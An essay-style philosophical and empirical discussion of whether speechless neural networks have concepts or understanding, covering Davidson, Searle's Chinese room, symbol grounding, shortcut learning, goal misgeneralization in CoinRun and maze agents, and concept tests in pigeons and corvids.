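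This shows at most that the evidence leaves the dog's beliefs open. Davidson admitted as much in *Thought and Talk* (1975), where he conceded that such considerations do not amount to an argument that speechless creatures have no thoughts. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the stronger argument on which he relied:

1. Anything that has thoughts at all (hopes, fears, intentions) has beliefs.
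2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of a belief has language.

Davidson's second premise rests on the idea that a belief can be mistaken. He thought that a creature with no grasp of that possibility merely responds to its surroundings. He proposed surprise, the discovery that things are not as one took them to be, as a sign that a creature does grasp it.

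The third premise depends on what Davidson called triangulation, the basis for his remark that "the possibility of thought comes with company". Murphy's teaching note *Donald Davidson* explains it with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to treat the other's scream as a sign of a lion. If one monkey, in poor light, reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, the other can notice the mistake. A monkey on its own might make the same mistake and suffer for it, but it would have nothing to compare its response with.

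A silent classifier fails the condition in the second premise because it cannot represent its own answer as mistaken. If it gives "strawberry" a probability of 0.6, it divides its confidence among the labels, but it does not hold a belief about its own belief. Its training partly resembles Davidson's triangle, with a photograph, a network that responds to it, and a person whose label shows whether the response was correct. But the network never responds to the labeller as someone else looking at the same strawberry, and it receives corrections without having to work out whose response was wrong. Davidson declined to decide whether computers lack rationality only because of their origin.

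Roskies argues that no single reading of "the concept of a belief" makes all the premises true. If it means the ability to predict what someone with a false belief will do, children acquire it at about four by the usual tests. But two-year-olds already talk about what they want and think, so the second premise is false. If other tests are right and infants have this ability before they speak, the third premise is false. If the concept requires only a grasp that things can differ from how one took them to be, as Davidson's remarks on surprise suggest, infants are again evidence against the third premise. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds one toy and then another being placed behind a screen. They looked longer when the screen came down to reveal one toy than when it revealed two.

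Davidson could reply that longer looking shows only that an infant has detected something unexpected, not that it has realised it was wrong. That reply seems fair, but as Roskies points out, the appeal to surprise offered a way to look for belief without relying on speech. If only surprise that the creature can describe counts, Davidson assumes the connection between belief and language that he meant to prove.

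### Explaining why

Alison Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, makes a narrower claim about understanding why something is so, which she distinguishes from knowing why. If a doctor tells a patient that a scan shows pneumonia because of a cloudy patch in the lung, the patient knows why the doctor gave that diagnosis but would not know how to interpret the next scan.

Hills holds that, in suitable circumstances, someone who understands why p, where q is the reason, can follow another person's explanation of p and give one in their own words. They can also conclude that p from the information that q, and identify q as the reason when told that p. They can do both of these in a similar case, with a new reason q′ and a new conclusion p′. The first premise is that understanding why requires all these abilities. On this premise, nothing without language understands why anything is so, because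 explaining something in one's own words requires language.

The pneumonia classifier outputs a diagnosis and never a reason, so it cannot identify q at all, in words or otherwise. Engineers could add a second output that outlined the cloudy patch on the scan. If the outline matched what had produced the diagnosis, the network would come fairly close to identifying q and q′ without words. It still could not follow a radiologist's explanation. Whether that matters depends on how strictly one reads "in their own words". A doctor who could no longer speak but could point to the right patch on every scan would surely still have some understanding of why the patients were ill.

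Under Hills's account, a system also fails to understand if it recites the right explanation but then misjudges the next case, as some language models do.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge for it

Brandom, Davidson and Hills hold that a network that picks out strawberries lacks something, but they don't explain what it would have to acquire to give reasons. The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith offered an answer in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). They distinguished knowledge that is in a system from knowledge that is available to the system. For example, the program EQUATION from the falling-objects example contains the strength of gravity, which a programmer can read and change for the Moon. But EQUATION cannot compare the number with anything, question it or use it for another problem.

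Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that what a neural network of their time had learned was spread over its weights and served only to produce the outputs it was trained on. They argued that children, after mastering a skill, redescribe it, turning the procedure into a representation that other parts of the mind can use. A child may keep reorganising a skill that already works, but training rarely does this for a network that already succeeds at its task.

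Karmiloff-Smith had seen this in children who tried to balance blocks on a narrow bar, some with a weight hidden in one end. Children of four or five often balanced even the weighted blocks, by feel. Children of six or seven put every block on the bar at its middle, and when the weighted ones fell off, they tended to say those blocks couldn't be balanced. By eight or nine, children could balance them again. The middle group had something like a theory that things balance at their centre, and for a time it made them worse at the task.

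Redescription happens in stages: knowledge first becomes usable elsewhere in the system, and only later can a person state it. Most of what a network would gain from redescription therefore doesn't require putting knowledge into words. If the strawberry classifier represented colour, texture and shape separately and could recombine them, it might handle a blue strawberry, or learn to recognise raspberries from a few examples because it already represented most of the relevant features. If it could also state its rule, people could question the rule, spot a bad case and correct it without collecting thousands of new photographs.

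They were judging the networks of 1993. A large language model can use one feature in many tasks, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, so some of its knowledge is available to the rest of the system in the first of these ways. A small network trained for one task may never have had another task in which to use what it learned.

### Knowing more than one can tell

If understanding requires reasons, people understand much less of what they do than they think. Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face among thousands and usually can't explain how. Elsewhere he gave the example of cyclists, who keep their balance by steering in the direction they are falling. For a given lean, doubling the speed requires a curve with four times the radius. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and knowing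 it would not help a beginner stay upright.

The psychologist Arthur Reber produced this kind of knowledge in the laboratory. In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), he had people memorise strings of letters such as P, T, V and X, without telling them that rules determined which letter could follow which. He then told them that rules existed and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed them. People got about 79 per cent right, when guessing would have given 50, but could not state the rules.

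What Reber's participants had learned is less certain. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau (1990) argued that they had mostly learned which pairs of letters occurred together. People who had studied only the pairs did about as well on most new strings as people who had studied whole strings, and people can often recognise the common pairs when they see them. So Reber's participants may have learned a different concept from the one he intended, and may have been able to report more of it than his questions brought out. They still couldn't give the rule that made a string correct, though they sorted most strings correctly.

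Brandom can accept all of this by saying that the participants had a disposition, like the parrot's, and understood only the things they could talk about, such as letters and tests. But he then has to say that an experienced doctor also has only a disposition when she sees at a glance that a patient is seriously ill and cannot say how she can tell. Most people would count that ability as a good part of what the doctor understands about illness.

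In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when an interviewer asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about why anyone would act that way, which outsiders could do just as well.

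Position influenced the shoppers' choices, just as it determined how the small network sorted stars and moons. Unlike the network, the shoppers could talk, but their explanations left out the effect of position, and an investigator who relied on them would have learned the wrong thing. This is true even though position may never have been a reason in the shoppers' minds, and may only have affected which pair they looked at last and so liked best.

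Sellars and Brandom were concerned with reasons that justify a claim, whereas Nisbett and Wilson were looking for the causes of a choice. A person may be good at giving justifications but bad at identifying causes. Someone who cannot tell what caused their judgment may therefore still have the concepts used in it, and their justification for the judgment does not show what caused it.

### Same and different without words

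In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson argues from Sellars's own premises that some animals have concepts. Sellars held that only particular things exist, so relations such as sameness are not items in the world that a creature could simply detect. He first thought that awareness of these relations requires language. Later he allowed that animals represent their surroundings with something like maps, which can represent much without containing concepts. For example, the size of a circle can stand for a city's population, and its position for the city's location. Nelson proposes that a task requires concepts if no creature could solve it using only such a map.

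Nelson applies this to experiments on crows and amazon parrots that Smirnova and colleagues published in 2021. The birds first learned to pick the card that matched a sample card in colour, shape or number of items. On new cards they were right 79 per cent of the time. Nelson thinks a map could explain this result, because the bird need only look for a visible feature. The birds then faced cards that shared no feature with the sample. If the sample had two different shapes, the right choice was the card that also had two different shapes. The birds chose correctly in 73 per cent of these trials, although nobody had trained them to match relations.

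Nelson argues that sameness does not belong on a map. If the distance between two marks meant "different", it could no longer represent the distance between two objects. Two things are also the same or different only in a particular respect. For example, we cannot say whether the cards in a pack are "different" without knowing whether the question is about suits or individual cards. Sameness therefore applies to features of things, and a creature that responds to it must represent more than the things themselves.

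The step about maps rests on one example, and Nelson presents it as a plausible conjecture. A cruder rule, picking the card whose two items differ in as many respects as the sample's, would also give the right answer in one of his illustrations. It fails in another, where the sample has a red circle and a yellow circle, which differ only in colour. The rule chooses the card with a green square and a green cross, which differ only in shape, but the right card has a green square and a blue cross. Success with cards like these requires tracking differences in colour separately from differences in shape.

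A small network that received the colours and shapes as inputs could do this with a few neurons. It would then have a concept of sameness by Nelson's test, because he judges by what the task requires, not by who performs it. Some readers will welcome this result for networks without language, and others will take it as proof that the test is too easy.

A follower of Sellars can also object that having concepts requires knowledge, and that knowledge requires recognising one's own reliability. Nelson replies that an implicit grasp of the difference between how things are and how they look is enough. He cites chimpanzees that watched an experimenter place grapes behind lenses that made small grapes look large and large ones small. All the chimpanzees tested learned to choose the grape that was really larger. Nelson knows of no comparable experiment with birds, so his evidence for telling appearance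 from reality and his evidence for matching relations come mainly from different species. However, chimpanzees that had learned to use symbols have also matched relations.

### Whether reasons define understanding

Defining understanding in general as the ability to give reasons depends on two claims. The first is that having a concept means grasping how it connects with others. This is persuasive, and it counts against a classifier that outputs only a label, but it is close to what the internal-model account already requires. The second is that only language can supply those connections. Roskies and Nelson give good reasons to doubt this, even if infants' looking times and birds' choices of card don't disprove it. Someone can still decide to use "understanding" only for what speakers have, but then the child, the cyclist and the experienced doctor would not understand many of the things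 they do best.

The requirement is much more convincing for understanding why. A detector may match a radiologist's score but lack her ability to say what in a scan indicates pneumonia, apply that reason to an unusual patient, and withdraw the diagnosis when a colleague points out a fault. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction explains why this is a difference in understanding and not only in communication, since the radiologist can use the reason for other purposes. A silent network might acquire part of this understanding if its knowledge became available for new tasks, but it could not exchange objections and replies.

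Another possibility is that language matters only as evidence of understanding. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that Davidson never meant to deny thoughts to creatures without language, and claimed only that nobody could confirm that they have them. On that reading, a network that can't explain itself may still understand its task, but we couldn't confirm that it does. Chen and colleagues would call this the difference between what indicates understanding and what constitutes it. But the shoppers' explanations suggest that this evidence can be unreliable. If engineers made the pneumonia classifier able to explain its diagnoses, it might cite the cloudy patch in the lung, which would justify the diagnosis even though the metal token had produced it.

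## Understanding as requiring meaning, contact with the world or experience

Some philosophers would deny that a network understood anything even if it passed every test, contained an accurate internal model and gave good reasons in fluent sentences. They think that its symbols have no meaning for it, that it has never had contact with the things its sentences are about, or that understanding has to be conscious.

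### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could work out unstated details, such as whether he ate the hamburger, because it contained general information about restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that it literally understood the stories.

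Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the questions or the answers. Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

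He later put the general argument into premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Rules for handling symbols do not by themselves amount to meaning and are not enough to produce it.
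4. Therefore a program does not by itself amount to a mind and is not enough to produce one.

Searle meant the room to support the premise about rules and meaning. He concluded only that running the right program could never be enough to make a machine think. He thought that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines. He also allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine, perhaps with a different chemistry from the brain's, if it had the same power to cause mental states.

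The argument applies easily to a neural network too, although a network contains no rule book about Chinese characters. The man could do the arithmetic of the strawberry classifier. He would receive a list of numbers, work through the layers, and hand back "949" without knowing that the numbers came from a photograph. Even for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, a first layer of 100 neurons needs 78,400 multiplications, which would take him about nine days at ten seconds each.

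The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought that Searle was exploiting our ignorance of how minds and meaning work. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. Similarly, a man with a pencil may work too slowly for us to recognise any understanding he produces. David Chalmers's objection, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a parody of Searle's argument. Recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. A running program, like baking, is a physical process and not just a text. Searle's answer was that a recipe specifies flour, while the same program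 can run on silicon, on water pipes or on a man with a pencil. That is a fair difference, but it doesn't show that understanding depends on a particular material.

### A larger system, or a robot

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of what runs the program, and the whole system, including the rules, notes and stored characters, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle also argued that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand too.

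Some critics deny that the man who memorises the rules becomes the system. The philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if someone asked the man in Chinese what he had for breakfast. The answer would not draw on the man's memories, and the opinions and personality it expressed would not be his. In Cole's view, if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a distinct person, so the man's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it. I think this defeats the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands". It doesn't show that anything does understand, and Searle was right to ask for a reason to think so. The argument is also much weaker for a classifier than for a chatbot, because a network that outputs only "949" gives no sign of a second person with memories and opinions.

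The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected with things. Searle observed that adding this connection already concedes his main point, that running a program is not enough. He also thought the addition changed nothing, because the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols, and he would not know that some of the symbols he passed out moved the robot's legs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with the main point but objected that Searle had shown only that a man in a robot's head provides the wrong kind of connection with the world. Fodor thought some other connection might still succeed, although he admitted that nobody knew which.

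### Dictionaries and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem of how words connect to what they stand for in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He argued that someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go endlessly from one unfamiliar word to another. He concluded that some words must be grounded, meaning that the speaker can pick out what they stand for through the senses, without relying on other words. Grounded words can then define new ones, so a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is.

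By this standard, the strawberry classifier may come closer to understanding than a language model trained only on text, because it can pick out strawberries in photographs. The language model can write pages about strawberries but can't recognise one. The classifier still falls well short of what Harnad wanted, because it depends on somebody else to point the camera and can't pick up or eat what it recognises. He also suspected that even a robot with grounded symbols might lack the feeling of understanding.

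The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, becomes very good at predicting how one of them will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. Its small talk is convincing, but then the other person reports being attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus couldn't help, since it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They take meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and the octopus has encountered only the words.

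Bender and Koller's octopus example combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about failure. The prediction has not held up well, since language models learn from the writing of millions of people, which includes a lot about bears and sticks, and a current model can give sensible advice on fending off a bear. The claim about meaning does not depend on the prediction. Even if the octopus had saved the islander's life, they could still have said that it didn't understand the words it used.

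A related example from Hilary Putnam, retold in the Harvard Gazette, challenges the internal-model account. An ant crawling through sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Most people would say the ant hasn't made a picture of Churchill, because it knows nothing of him. If resemblance isn't enough for a picture, then a structure inside a network could resemble a domain without being about it. But the ant's line resembles Churchill by accident, while a network's internal model arises from data that came from the domain, and several philosophers think this history is what makes the model about the domain.

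### Meaning through other people

On the causal-historical account of reference, people who never met Napoleon can refer to him because they learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. As Chen and colleagues explain, some philosophers extend this account to language models. They argue that a model trained on the writing of millions of people who had seen and eaten strawberries belongs to such a chain, so its word "strawberry" can refer to strawberries, just as our words refer to things we know only from books. Critics reply that reference also requires the senses, or an intention to communicate.

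On this account "949" could also refer to strawberries, through the people who checked the photographs, whatever rule the network had learned.

History alone is therefore a poor account of understanding, as an example in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) shows. Two language models train on the same text, which contains one sentence in which Benny slams a door. Both learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on a link between slamming and doors, and the other on a link between Benny and doors. The model that relies on Benny has learned the wrong thing, but their history doesn't show that either model understands the sentence better, because both got their connection to doors from the same text.

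### Meaning as a place among other words

Inferential accounts, such as Brandom's, hold that an expression's meaning lies in its relations to other expressions. Text contains many of these relations, like the one between "buying a car" and "buying a vehicle", so a system might learn them without encountering a car.

Søgaard uses the distinction between inference and reference to map the debate about language models. He asks four yes-or-no questions:

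- Do the models grasp inferential relations?
- Do their words refer to things because of the models' internal organisation?
- Do their words refer because of outside causes, such as training text and the people who wrote it?
- Does reference through outside causes belong only to chatbots fine-tuned on human feedback?

Four such questions allow 16 combinations of answers, though Søgaard notes that one arguably can't answer yes to both questions about outside causes, which would leave 12. He finds that people have argued for only five. Searle answers no to all four questions, as do Bender and Koller. Søgaard defends a sixth combination, in which all language models grasp inferential relations and their words refer through both internal organisation and outside causes. He suggests that colour words may get their reference mainly from the way a model arranges them, and names mainly from a chain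 of speakers.

Søgaard's evidence for internal organisation comes partly from translation. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, with related words close together. The arrangement is similar in different languages, so researchers could match the points for one language to those for another and extract a bilingual dictionary without showing the system any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only inferential relations. That seems too strong to me. If "cat" is related to "dog" and "milk" in English much as "Katze" is to "Hund" and "Milch" in German, then matching the two patterns requires no contact with cats. He also cites matches between word arrangements and the arrangements in image networks, which are better evidence. He calls the result weak reference because it links words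 to another representation of the world, not to the world itself.

Søgaard rejects the view that a language model's words refer to things only once feedback training has turned it into a chatbot. He imagines feedback training that happens to change none of the model's weights. On the view he rejects, only the chatbot's words would refer, even though the chatbot and the model would be identical, and he finds this absurd. But anyone who thinks that history matters to meaning has to accept that identical systems can differ in what they mean. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another Alex, similar in all relevant respects, would have left it in the same internal state, but many people would say that it understands only the Alex it has met. Søgaard's own account of meaning includes outside causes, so it has to allow for such cases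 too.

His account also gives little support to the idea that specialised networks understand their tasks. He equates having inferential meaning with having a world model, and he requires that model to cover a large share of everyday concepts. He sets this requirement to avoid saying that a water clock understands time, but it also excludes the strawberry classifier.

### Whether understanding has to be felt

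Searle originally wrote about whether thoughts have content, not about how understanding feels. He later connected the two, and by 2010 he was describing the Chinese room as a demonstration about consciousness. The case for requiring experience is strongest when the thing to be understood is itself an experience. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love. Similarly, understanding someone's grief plausibly requires some sense of what grief is like.

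Understanding a falling stone seems less likely to require a particular feeling than understanding love does. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether someone understands, since people often feel that they understand something and turn out to be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that even with love, experience might be the only way to acquire the right internal model, but the model itself would be the understanding. They report that most people who raise experience in discussions of AI do so either to reject it as a requirement or to deny that machines understand.

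A more general difficulty concerns zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If understanding English required experience, nobody could distinguish people who understood it from zombies who didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that natural selection couldn't favor one over the other either, because predators and mates would treat both alike. This makes experience an awkward requirement for anyone who expects understanding to explain what a system can do, though it doesn't prove that experience is irrelevant. It is therefore reasonable to require experience for understanding people and their feelings, but not for understanding most other things.

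### A network that only plays a board game

Critics can always object that a classifier trained on photographs of strawberries has missed most of what strawberries are. The objection is weaker for a board game. A list of what is on each of the board's 64 squares completely specifies a position in Othello, and people can play by post or in their heads without touching a board. If a network receives the positions and legal moves in training, it is hard to name anything else it needs contact with. Similarly, Chen and colleagues argue that, on a causal-historical view, agents in virtual environments need contact only with the virtual things they are supposed to understand.

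Contact can still be incomplete. If the training score rewards only legal moves, it gives the network no reason to tell winning from losing, and winning is most of the point of the game for people. There is also a subtler problem with symbols. In one simple game, two players take turns to choose numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Arranged as

2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8

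the numbers turn this into noughts and crosses, because the rows, columns and diagonals are exactly the sets of three that add up to 15. A network trained on records of moves under arbitrary labels could not tell which game it was playing. Its history might settle which game the labels refer to, but what it learned would be the structure that the two games share.

Searle objects that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding what they mean. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program for a person to carry out with paper and pencil. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the person doesn't need to know that the symbols are chess moves, or even that chess exists. If following the rules gives that person no understanding of chess, then by Searle's reasoning it gives a computer none either.

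### What tests could show if Searle is right

If Searle is right, no behavioural test could show that a network understands its task, because the Chinese room would pass it. Looking inside the network wouldn't show this either, because any feature or internal model that investigators found would be part of a computation that the man in the room could carry out by hand. Searle granted that we would credit a robot with understanding if it behaved enough like a person, but thought we would stop doing so once we learned that a program explained its behaviour. Adding language to a network that lacks it wouldn't help, because the room also produces fluent answers.

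Investigators could still find out which concept the network had learned. Suppose the man in the room is working through the strawberry classifier's arithmetic. People outside can send him the numbers for a photograph of a blue strawberry and see whether he returns 949. They can also alter one of his intermediate sums and see whether his answer changes. These results don't depend on whether he, the papers or the whole room understands anything.

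"Strawberry" and "colour" are the investigators' words, but whether the output changes when they reduce the red values in a photograph does not depend on how anyone interprets it. This modest kind of finding can therefore hold even if Searle was right that any information in the room exists only for the programmers and interpreters outside.

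## Why a network that cannot speak is hard to check

Whatever one decides to call understanding, investigators can try to find out which concept a network has learned by testing it or by looking inside it. With people there is usually a quicker way. A doctor who wonders why a colleague has diagnosed pneumonia can ask, and the colleague can point to a cloudy patch on the scan. A classifier whose only output is a diagnosis can't be asked. The argument that this makes such a network hard to check has three premises and a conclusion:

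1. Any finite set of tests leaves many rules that would have given the same answers.
2. When a person is applying the rule, we can eliminate most of the others by asking which one it is.
3. A network trained only on its task has no language in which to answer.
4. So with such a network, we can narrow down the rules only by running more tests or by examining its internals.

This conclusion implies only that a learned concept is harder to verify in a network that cannot speak than in a person.

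The difficulty of checking a silent network doesn't show that it has no concept at all, because the premises are only about what investigators can find out. The small network that sorted stars from moons was already going by position before Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes. Once a network's weights are frozen, they determine an output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever try. Its outputs therefore match exactly one of the rules that fit the tests, even if nobody knows which, and even if that rule is too untidy to put into a sentence. Concluding that the network has no concept would require another premise, such as Brandom's view that having a concept requires giving and asking for reasons. That view may be right, but it doesn't depend on whether networks are hard to check. The alternative premise is that a system has a concept only if we can find out which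 one by asking. This would imply that someone who lost their speech after a stroke also lost their concepts, even if they could still sort the cutlery.

### Sixteen kinds of fruit

A small example is enough to prove the first premise. A network has to pick out strawberries and receives four yes-or-no facts about each fruit: whether it is red, speckled, pointed and leafy at the top. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible kinds of fruit. A rule answers yes or no for each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Each labelled example of a new kind halves the number of rules that still fit. After examples of 10 different kinds,

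2¹⁶⁻¹⁰ = 2⁶ = 64

rules remain, and all of them have a perfect record so far. For any of the six kinds that the network hasn't met, 32 of these rules answer yes and 32 answer no. The examples by themselves therefore give no reason to expect one answer over the other.

Suppose the designers meant the network to learn "red and speckled". The simpler rule "red" gives a different answer only for the four kinds of fruit that are red but not speckled. If the 10 examples include none of these, both rules are among the 64 that fit. A held-out test may not distinguish them either. Two more examples would reduce the 64 rules to 16, but both rules would still fit if those examples also included none of the four kinds.

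Six more examples would settle the matter here, but examples can't settle it for pictures. Even small pictures can take so many forms that a million labelled examples leave practically all of them untested. It matters that the network can't produce a sentence like "I go by colour" because that sentence, if true, would eliminate more rules than any test engineers could run.

### Why training favours some rules

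Although the count includes 64 rules, training is more likely to find some than others. If every rule were equally likely, networks would do no better than guessing on new inputs, but they usually do well on new inputs of the same kind. The difference comes partly from the network's design, which is why a convolutional network could not have sorted stars and moons by position. It also comes partly from the training algorithm, which improves the weights in small steps and so tends to find rules that improve performance early in training.

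LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) worked out such a case mathematically in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of yes-or-no properties, and the right answer depends on whether the first two differ. A third property is not part of the rule but agrees with the right answer in nearly all the training examples. Neither of the first two properties helps alone, because half the inputs that have it should get a yes and half a no. The third property is useful from the first small adjustment in training.

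They proved that a two-layer network learns the third property first, exponentially fast, and that this then holds back its learning of the intended rule. If exceptions are rare enough, the trained network gets nearly all the ordinary examples right and nearly all the exceptions wrong. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the intended rule if the third property were absent. The count of fruit rules included only rules that fit every example, but here the network learns the shortcut even though some training examples contradict it.

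The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of properties grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the intended rule too but keeps the shortcut, with each in a separate group of neurons. The question of which concept such a network learned would have two correct answers.

### The coin at the end of the level

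In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of networks that keep their skill after a distribution shift but use it for the wrong purpose. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and the algorithm strengthens whatever leads to a higher score. One of their tasks was CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them.

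When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles competently. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going right had earned the same points as getting the coin, and the network had learned to go right.

A score alone could have hidden this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a network trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since a character often runs into a coin that lies in its path. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the network's score could be mistaken for a half-learned interest in coins.

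Rules other than "go right" also fit. The network might have learned to go to the wall, which had always been beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The test separated these two rules because somebody had thought of both, but it could not exclude a rule nobody had thought of that also sends the character through the wall.

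More varied training greatly reduced the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which a network trained on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth learned to find coins anywhere.

Such telling cases have to be common enough to affect the score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. Training that stops once the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible may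 therefore leave this rule in place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting a second program choose the mazes. It looks for mazes with high regret, which is the best possible score minus the network's score. If the network ignores the cheese, the second program will move the cheese away from the corner until the network stops ignoring it. The researchers proved that a network that nearly minimises its worst possible regret will do nearly as well as possible in any maze from the same range. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but did not always succeed. With this approach, nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance, but it requires a supply of new situations and a correct score for each. These are easy to get for mazes but not in a hospital.

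### When nobody can move the coin

Researchers who train networks on patients' tissue can't choose which properties of a tumour occur together. In March 2026, University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reported an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The networks it examined predict genetic and molecular properties of a tumour from microscope images, which would be faster and cheaper than a laboratory test. One such property is a mutation in the BRAF gene. The mutation often occurs with microsatellite instability, a sign that the tumour repairs its DNA badly. A network can therefore score well at predicting the mutation by detecting signs of the instability.

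The researchers couldn't separate the two properties in a patient, so they held one constant. When they tested networks only on tumours with the instability, or only on high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially. In some tasks the networks had been just over 80 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for a prediction based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists already record. The underlying paper, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, traces the problem to strong dependencies in the training data.

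This method works only for properties that somebody recorded. If a network relied on a stain that one laboratory used, and nobody had noted which laboratory prepared each slide, researchers would have no subgroups to compare.

### Testing animals

Psychologists who study animals have long worked with subjects that can't explain themselves. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner made a slight, unconscious movement as the taps reached the right number. This shortcut gave the same answers as arithmetic whenever someone who knew the answer was watching, so Hans was right in front of most audiences.

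The simplest way to check whether an animal has only memorised its training examples is to show it new ones. In *Concept Learning in Animals*, Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues describe pigeons that learned to peck one of four keys for photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. After training on 10 photographs of each, they were right 81 per cent of the time on the old photographs and 64 per cent on new ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In a later experiment, the researchers varied the number of photographs per category. Pigeons that had seen only one cat, one flower, one car and one chair learned fastest but got just 27 per cent of new photographs right. Those trained on four examples per category got 45 per cent right, and those trained on 12 got 62 per cent. Other pigeons never saw the same photograph twice and still reached 70 per cent. Remembering individual pictures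 can't fully explain that, but the result doesn't show which resemblances between the pictures the pigeons were using.

New pictures are an even better test when the intended concept is a relation such as "same" or "different", because the right answer then doesn't depend on which pictures are used. In *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept*, magpies learned to judge whether two pictures were the same, with training sets that grew from 8 pictures to 128. Eight pictures make only 64 ordered pairs, which an animal might memorise, while 128 make 16,384. With the largest set, the magpies did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones, matching nutcrackers and monkeys and outperforming pigeons. With only eight, magpies and nutcrackers transferred part of what they had learned to new pictures, and did so better than monkeys or pigeons. A failure after training on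 a small set may therefore mean only that the animal had too little reason to learn the relation.

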